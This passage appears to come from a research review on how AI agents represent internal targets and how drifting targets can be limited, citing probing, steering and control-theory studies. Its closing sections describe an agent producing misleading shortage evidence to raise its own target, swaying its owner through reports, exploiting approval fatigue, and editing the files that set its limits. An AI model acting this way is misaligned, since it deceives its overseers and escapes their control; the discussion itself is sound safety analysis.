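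The experimenter can distinguish an internal target from an average of the last twenty evenings by telling the agent to hold only 80 units tonight. The target should fall at once, while the average should fall gradually.

An agent can also use an average to decide when to stop. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) describes agents that collect reward from patches that run down with use. The best rule is to leave a patch when its reward rate drops below the average for the whole environment. Suppose a bush yields 10 berries in the first minute and 10 percent fewer each minute after that. A forager used to an average of 5 berries a minute leaves after seven minutes, while one used to 8 leaves after three.

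A record of this average could pass all three tests, even though the forager wants as many berries as it can get. The laboratory therefore also needs to offer a free surplus, which a maximizer would take. The direction of the change also helps distinguish an average from a target, because a higher average makes the forager leave each bush sooner, whereas a higher target would make it stay longer.

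### A baseline in the training program

Many training programs keep a running average of the agent's scores, called a baseline, just to reduce noise. After each attempt, the program makes the chosen action more likely in proportion to its score minus the baseline.

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between action A, which scores 102, and action B, which scores 100. In the standard method, the log-odds of A rise by half the score after A and fall by half the score after B. Without a baseline, the changes are +51 and −50, which average +0.5. Subtracting a baseline of 101 from each score makes the change +0.5 after either action, which keeps the average the same but removes the large swings.

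If the scores later rise to 152 and 150, a baseline of 151 again gives +0.5 each time. The baseline has risen by 50 points with the agent's success, but training still favours A to the same extent. The same is true of any baseline that doesn't depend on the action chosen.

The baseline is part of the training program, so the agent doesn't need it after training. Some designs compute it in the same network that chooses the actions, so a probe might find it there. But if altering it doesn't change what the agent does, it isn't the agent's goal.

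### Goals in mazes and puzzles

The clearest examples of internal goals come from small game-playing networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent trained to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 groups of activations tracked the cheese's location.

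The researchers replaced these activations with ones from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. Raising one of the network's 32,768 activations at that stage often sent the agent towards a spot the researchers chose. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

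Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Their probes showed which squares the agent would later enter and where it would push each box. They used the probes' weights to make the agent take a longer route than it preferred, or push a box along one. When they intervened in the network's last layer, this worked in 98.8 percent of attempts for the agent's route and 80.6 percent for a box's. With random probes, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

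Both studies identify where an agent is heading, but not how much of something counts as enough for it. The puzzle also fixes the marked squares, so solving one level doesn't raise the Sokoban agent's target for the next.

### Goals that a language model reads again

A language model's goal may not stay in its activations. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of two to four small tasks to program in order. Attention heads are the parts of a network that bring information from earlier text to the current position, and a few of them carried enough information about the next task to make the model do it in a different programming language.

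The researchers then replaced what 250 of these heads read from the task list with what those heads would have read in another prompt. The model wrote code for the other prompt's task about 94 percent of the time. In a separate test, the researchers copied the signal for how much of the list was already done. The model then chose the task they had predicted 57 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent when they used random heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model repeatedly reads the goal from the prompt and compares it with the progress so far.

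If a warehouse model works the same way, a rising target could be stored in its text and reappear in its activations whenever it reads that text. A laboratory could test this by changing only what the model reads from its record of past results, replacing a run of successes with a run of failures. If the model then stops at a lower stock, the record is affecting its target or its forecast, and the bonus test could help to show which. A negative result would be less informative, because networks can often carry the same information by other routes. Blocking 122 attention heads from reading the tasks barely affected the coding model, but blocking 250 sharply reduced its performance.

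### How long to think and when to answer

The nearest evidence for a stopping point comes from research on how long models reason before they answer. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model's activations just before it began to work on a maths question. The probe's estimate of how much the model would write correlated with the actual amount at 0.84. Steering the activations made the model reason for longer or stop sooner, depending on the direction.

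The researchers found this direction by comparing hard questions with easy ones. It may therefore represent how difficult a question looks, and a model with a fixed standard would also spend longer on a harder question. Steering a forecast can also change when a model stops. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), steering towards higher confidence shortened responses by 8.4 to 20 percent and slightly reduced accuracy.

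*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) best separates a forecast from a standard. The researchers let models decline to answer multiple-choice questions. The forecast is the model's confidence that its answer is right, and the standard is the confidence level above which it tends to answer. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77 percent confidence. When the researchers instructed it to use various thresholds, the instructed threshold and its earlier confidence affected its choices about equally.

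When they steered another model, Gemma 3 27B, from low to high confidence, the share of questions it declined fell from 66.5 to 7 percent. They attribute 67 percent of this effect to changed confidence and 26 percent to a changed rule for using it. These percentages are weaker evidence than the instructed thresholds, because their measure of confidence includes the probability the model assigns to declining, which is almost the outcome they want to explain.

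The study doesn't locate the threshold inside the network or test whether success moves it. A follow-up could tell a model that its last twenty answers were right, measure its confidence on new questions with no option to decline, and then ask the same questions with that option. If the model declined more often at the same confidence than it did without being told of its success, its standard would have risen.

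### Signals that follow success

Other researchers have found internal quantities that do change with success. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used 300 artificial conversations in which a player had to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". They compared a small model's activations before and after the player's text satisfied the rule. The difference gave a direction that also tracked the model's confidence of succeeding at other tasks. On maths problems, the signal along this direction fell just before the model changed its approach, and steering it upward made the model change its approach less often.

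Training also changed this signal. After Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer certain words, the preferred word had the highest value among the options in 36 percent of trials, up from 21 percent. But two other results suggest that the signal is a forecast of success rather than a target. Raising an option's value in the user's message didn't make the model choose it more often. Steering towards high value made the model's code shorter and its explanations briefer, whereas a model with a higher target would be expected to do more work.

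In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) found a signal resembling prediction error in Llama 3 70B. While the model learned a simple two-choice game, one internal feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the errors of a standard learning program, and switching that feature off made the model play worse. A prediction error shrinks once success becomes expected, so it can't store a lasting target, although it could help update one.

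*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) shows that less than 1 percent of a layer's activations can be enough to predict whether a model will succeed. Setting the top 1 percent to zero in one layer at a time reduced a model's accuracy on maths problems from 75 to 20 percent on average, while zeroing random activations had little effect. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary. A drop in accuracy also can't show that a target has fallen, because damage to the model's reasoning would have the same effect.

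Here is how these studies do on the three tests:

| Study | Internal quantity | Predicts the stopping point | Changes with past success | Moves the stopping point when altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues | Location of the cheese | Destination only | Not tested | Destination only |
| Bush and colleagues | Planned route | Route only | Not tested | Route only |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Next task | Next task only | Not tested | Next task only |
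| Sheng and colleagues | Planned length of reasoning | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Confidence in an answer | Whether the model answers | Not tested | Whether the model answers |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expected success | When the model changes approach | Yes | How often the model changes approach |
| Demircan and colleagues | Prediction error | Not tested | Yes | Changes choices only |
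| Xu and colleagues | Expected success | Not tested | Not tested | Changes accuracy only |

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes a related signal, an internal estimate of how well a system is doing relative to its goals. A fall in that estimate could mean either that the target has risen or that the system's state has worsened. The duller response to reward in rats on cocaine is ambiguous in the same way.

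### Comparing checkpoints

Drift is easiest to look for within one run, while the network's weights stay the same. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes agents that adapt to new tasks through their activations, with their weights frozen. To study drift during training, researchers have to compare checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages.

A probe fitted to one checkpoint may misread another because training can change how a network represents the same information. Suppose an early checkpoint stores a target of 100 as the pair of activations (100, 0), and the probe reads the first number. If training rotates this representation by 30 degrees, the same target becomes (87, 50). The old probe gives 87, although the target hasn't moved. If the target had risen to 115, the probe would give 100 and miss the rise.

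These changes can be large. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. A correction that could rotate, stretch and shift the activations restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases, while rotation alone recovered about half of what was lost. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared checkpoints of a small language model at steps 3,000 and 143,000. A description of one checkpoint's activations explained 91 percent of their variation, but did worse than guessing the average when applied to the other checkpoint. After a rotation, it explained 73 percent.

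Some probes last much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) found that a probe trained at step 200,000, when given one success and one failure from the final checkpoint, could still tell which was which about 75 percent of the time. How well a probe transfers can also depend on where in the text it is applied. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes worked almost equally well before and after post-training when applied to the text a model was reading, but transferred only partly at the point where the model was about to answer.

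Correcting the old probe can also hide a real change in the target. If the target rises by 15 units in every situation between two checkpoints, a correction fitted to ordinary warehouse runs may subtract those 15 units as if only the representation had changed. The researcher should instead check that both checkpoints stop at the target when the instructions set it at 80, 100 or 120 units, fit the correction to those runs, and then apply it to runs with no stated target.

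Training a new probe at each checkpoint would avoid the correction. Bush and colleagues did this every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and found that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time as its internal plans became clearer. To track a reference level, the researcher would calibrate each new probe on the same instructed targets and check its estimates against the checkpoint's actual stopping points. Steering each checkpoint by the equivalent of 20 units should move its stopping point by about 20. If it doesn't, a rise in the probe's estimate is weak evidence that the target has risen.

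## How can a reference level be allowed to move within limits?

An agent is sometimes right to raise its target. Suppose customers start taking 150 units a day from the warehouse instead of 50. A program with a fixed target of 100 restocks to 100 every evening and records no error, although a third of the next day's demand goes unmet. A program that raises its target after every success will soon meet the demand, but it will keep raising the target until the warehouse is full. Nguy (2026), in *Allostatic Control Systems*, calls the fixed program's failure the misapplied-homeostat problem, in which a system competently holds a level that no longer serves its purpose.

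### A fast loop and a slow loop

Nguy proposes two loops. A fast loop acts on the current reference level, and a slow loop decides from time to time whether to move it. To test one version, Nguy simulated a system that gives each case a score between 0 and 1 and acts if the score reaches a threshold, much as a hospital monitor sounds an alarm. This threshold is the reference level. The penalty is 1 point for acting on a false case and 2 points for missing a real one. The threshold that minimizes the penalty is about 0.50 when 35 percent of cases are real, 0.55 when 15 percent are, and 0.44 when 65 percent are.

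At each checkpoint, the slow loop uses known outcomes to estimate what those cases would have cost with a threshold 0.03 lower and with one 0.03 higher. The signal $e_j$ is the cost at the lower threshold minus the cost at the higher one, so it is positive when a higher threshold would have been cheaper. The threshold then moves in the direction of the signal by

$$|\Delta_j| = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |e_j| \le 0.02 \\ \min\{0.01,\; 0.1\,(|e_j| - 0.02)\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

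If the result falls outside the permitted range of 0.25 to 0.75, the program uses the nearest end of the range. A signal of 0.06 raises the threshold by 0.004. A signal of 0.2 would raise it by 0.018, but the maximum step limits the increase to 0.01.

Before the main runs, Nguy registered the prediction that the slow loop would do better if it waited for mature evidence. The system received outcomes for only about three quarters of cases, after an average delay of about 50 decisions. The waiting version of the slow loop grouped cases into batches of 50 and used a batch only after at least 35 of its outcomes had arrived. It took the oldest usable batch first, never used one twice, and discarded any that became too old. The comparison version had the same update rule, maximum step and range, but used the latest available outcomes.

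Waiting raised the average cost by 1.51 percent over 100 paired runs, whereas Nguy had defined success as an improvement of at least 3 percent. The patient version did worse in 71 runs and better in 24 because its corrections came too late. Conditions changed every 1,000 decisions, and after the first change the patient version failed to get near the new best threshold in time on 94 runs, compared with 81 for the other version. A batch typically became usable only 200 decisions after its first case, and about 16 percent of batches could never become usable because the system would never learn enough of their outcomes.

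The update rule was too slow for these conditions, even without the delay caused by the evidence rules. The patient version moved its threshold at about 48 of 79 checkpoints, by an average of about 0.003. After the first change, the best threshold was 0.06 higher. Reaching it would take about twenty average moves in the same direction, and there were only about twenty checkpoints before the next change.

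A threshold fixed at 0.49 had almost exactly the same cost as the comparison version, so moving the level brought hardly any benefit here. However, Nguy calculated that ideal thresholds would have cut the cost by 9.69 percent. A controller that detected each change immediately but could move the threshold only 0.01 per checkpoint would have cut it by 5.02 percent, or by 1.63 percent if it detected each change 100 decisions late.

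This is a test of one mechanism on invented data, and Nguy doesn't extend the result to other ways of governing a level. The test also reveals little about the permitted range, because the update rule can't produce a threshold outside 0.25 to 0.75, whatever the evidence, and the best thresholds were all well inside that range.

### A setpoint that returns to its baseline

Limited movement was more useful in a simulation by Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*. Groups of six simulated animals searched for food and groomed or attacked one another. Some groups had a fixed energy setpoint of 0.7. In others, the setpoint $I$ changed with a stress signal $C$, which rises when the animals' needs go unmet and falls when food and company are plentiful:

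$$\frac{dI}{dt} = -2\,\frac{dC}{dt} + 0.001\,(0.7 - I)$$

Rising stress lowers the setpoint, so the animals need less food when it is scarce. The last term weakly pulls the setpoint toward an anchor of 0.7, and Khan also kept the setpoint between 0.5 and 1.0.

Khan ran each type of group 24 times in each of three worlds. Animals with the moving setpoint lived 13 percent longer on average than those with the fixed one. When friendly contact also made them less easily stressed, they lived 29 percent longer. The advantage grew as the food supply became more variable. Khan acknowledges that the model leaves out the wear and tear of constant adjustment, so it probably overstates these gains.

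The simulation has no ratchet, so it doesn't show that an anchor and a range can contain one. Good times raise the setpoint only while stress is falling, and stress can't fall below zero.

It does suggest how a range can go wrong. If stress rises by 0.3 and soon falls by 0.3, the equation, ignoring the weak pull, lowers the setpoint from 0.7 to 0.1 and then raises it back to 0.7. But if the program stops the setpoint at 0.5, it falls by only 0.2, and the recovery then carries it up to the ceiling of 1.0, although stress is no lower than before. The pull takes about 700 steps to halve the excess. Without an anchor, the setpoint would stay at 1.0 until stress changed again.

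### Making repetition lose its value

Another approach is to make each repetition of an action worth less. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) draws on hormesis, in which small doses help and large doses harm. In this model, each action has a short pleasant effect on people, followed by a longer and weaker unpleasant one. If the agent repeats the action too quickly, the unpleasant effects pile up until another repetition does more harm than good.

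In one example, an AI makes paperclips for an office that needs about one an hour. With the model adjusted for this office, the total value is highest at 0.015 clips a minute and falls to zero at about 0.025. For an office that needs a batch of five, the chosen setting puts the peak at five clips and the limit at about twelve.

These limits come from numbers that people choose, and some choices produce no limit. At very high rates both effects level off, the pleasant one at a strength of 1 and the unpleasant one at 3. If someone set the unpleasant effect to level off below 1, the pleasant effect would always outweigh it once the agent worked fast enough. Henry and colleagues warn that designers must exclude such settings and secure the reward model against tampering. They tested the idea only in simulation, with assumed figures for how people feel.

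The same kind of opposing reaction is central to Koob and Le Moal's theory of addiction, where it makes a rat take more cocaine. An agent has a reason to stop if it counts the later discomfort against the action that caused it, but a reason to act again if it looks only for immediate relief. Henry and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend building in a preference for long-term welfare.

They also suggest starting with a low limit and raising it as people come to trust the reward model. The limit is then a moving reference level. If every trouble-free month raised it and nothing lowered it, the limit would ratchet upward as the warehouse target does.

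### Limiting the warehouse target

The warehouse rule adds three units after every success. Here is what five restrictions would do to a target of 100 if every evening were a success:

| Restriction | Target after 10 evenings | Target after 1,000 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 3,100 |
| Pull of 0.05 toward 100 | 124 | 160 |
| Range of 50 to 150 | 130 | 150 |
| Maximum step of 1 unit | 110 | 1,100 |
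| Rise only after customers go short | 100 if none do | 100 if none do |
| Owner approves 97 percent of rises | 129 | About 3,010 |

The pull holds the target down even when a higher one is needed. Suppose demand is 200 units, and the program moves its target a tenth of the way there each evening. With a pull of 0.05 toward 100, the target settles at about 167 and some demand continues to go unmet. Engineers meet a similar problem in adaptive controllers, whose internal settings can drift. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026) note in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* that a pull of this kind can leave a lasting bias or slow learning. The pull also stops working if the agent can move the anchor, for example by replacing the original 100 with last month's target.

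A range gives the firmest limit, but Paredes Salazar and Goel point out that someone has to know suitable bounds in advance. If demand reaches 200, a ceiling of 150 is too low. Nguy adds that a level at its ceiling doesn't show how much higher the updating rule would have set it. The warehouse log would show 150 whether the rule produced 151 or 3,000, so the program should also record the unrestricted figure.

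Engineers sometimes limit the consequences of a level instead of the level itself. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) describes a reference governor, a supervisor that passes on the requested level unless it predicts that the system would break a constraint. In that case, it moves the level as far toward the request as it safely can. A governor could let the warehouse target rise to 200 if there were room, without anyone having to revise a range. But for the same reason, it would let a ratchet start climbing again whenever the program rented more space. A fixed budget would be a better constraint if the program couldn't enlarge it.

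The usual guarantee for a governor assumes that its prediction model doesn't change. When the model learns from new data, a level that looked safe at one step may look unsafe at the next. Oveissi and Goel let their governor lower the level in such cases, but they don't prove that it will always stay within the constraints. An agent that could influence the data might also make a dangerous level look safe.

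A maximum step only slows drift. It gives the owner almost three years instead of one to notice a target of 1,100, but it also slows useful corrections, as Nguy's 5.02 percent shows. The maximum must also be set per period of time, because if it applies to each update and the agent decides when to update, the agent can take a hundred small steps in an evening.

### Evidence that the agent can shape

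Under the ratchet rule, success raises the target. Requiring evidence of a shortage before raising it prevents this. Paredes Salazar and Goel used a similar rule in a controller that steadied a metal beam with one shaker while another vibrated it. When the controller kept adjusting its settings after the vibration had died down, the settings drifted and control got worse. Freezing them while the vibration stayed low prevented the drift. Those settings were means of control, not goals, but a designer could likewise freeze a reference level while it is serving its purpose.

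Strict evidence rules can also prevent useful movement. When Nguy required 90 percent of a batch's outcomes instead of 70, the threshold did not move at more than 99 percent of checkpoints. Even complete evidence can mislead. In a test where the scores contained no information about the outcomes, the patient version moved its threshold more than twice as far in total as in the main test, and its costs were 1.1 percent higher than the comparison version's. Some movement was justified even in that test, because missing a real case still cost more than acting on a false one.

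The most serious weakness is that the agent may produce the evidence for moving its own target. If a higher target benefits the warehouse program, it can order late, let customers go short and then report the shortage. Nguy calls this policy-shaped evidence and proposes checking whether a nearby level would have served the same demand better. A shortage caused by a late order fails that check, since a target of 103 would have left the shelves just as empty. But the check requires delivery records that the program can't alter, and Nguy doesn't claim to protect against deliberately misleading evidence.

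### Approval and control of the limits

Human approval can fail through inattention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97 percent of requests to take an action, but reject 39 percent of proposed plans. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command, only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support an automated alternative. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people with more at stake might be more careful.

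A small maximum step could make this worse by turning one large change into many routine requests. At three units a time, going from 100 to 200 takes 34 approvals. If the owner refuses 3 percent of the requests and the program resubmits them the next evening, the refusals delay the rise by about one evening. The owner would do better to approve a few large changes, with the original target shown beside each new target.

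Even an attentive owner may approve a rise because the program's reports have persuaded her that she needs more stock. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the system to how they would have developed without it. An owner could approximate this comparison by asking someone who never sees the reports to estimate how much stock she needs.

All these restrictions depend on the agent being unable to rewrite them. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) describes a configuration tool that blocks an agent from widening its own scope, even if the owner asks in conversation, because the tool can't verify that the request came from the owner. The owner has to edit the configuration file directly. This blocks only one route, since an agent with general command-line access could also edit the file.

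Other designs let the agent change less. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026) fixes the goal, the stopping condition, the evaluator and the budget, and lets the agent choose only from a list of approved changes to how it learns. The self-modifying system in *Hyperagents* (2026) can rewrite much of its own code, but not its evaluator, its task data or the number of rounds it may run. The paper suggests letting such a system modify more of these parts in future work.
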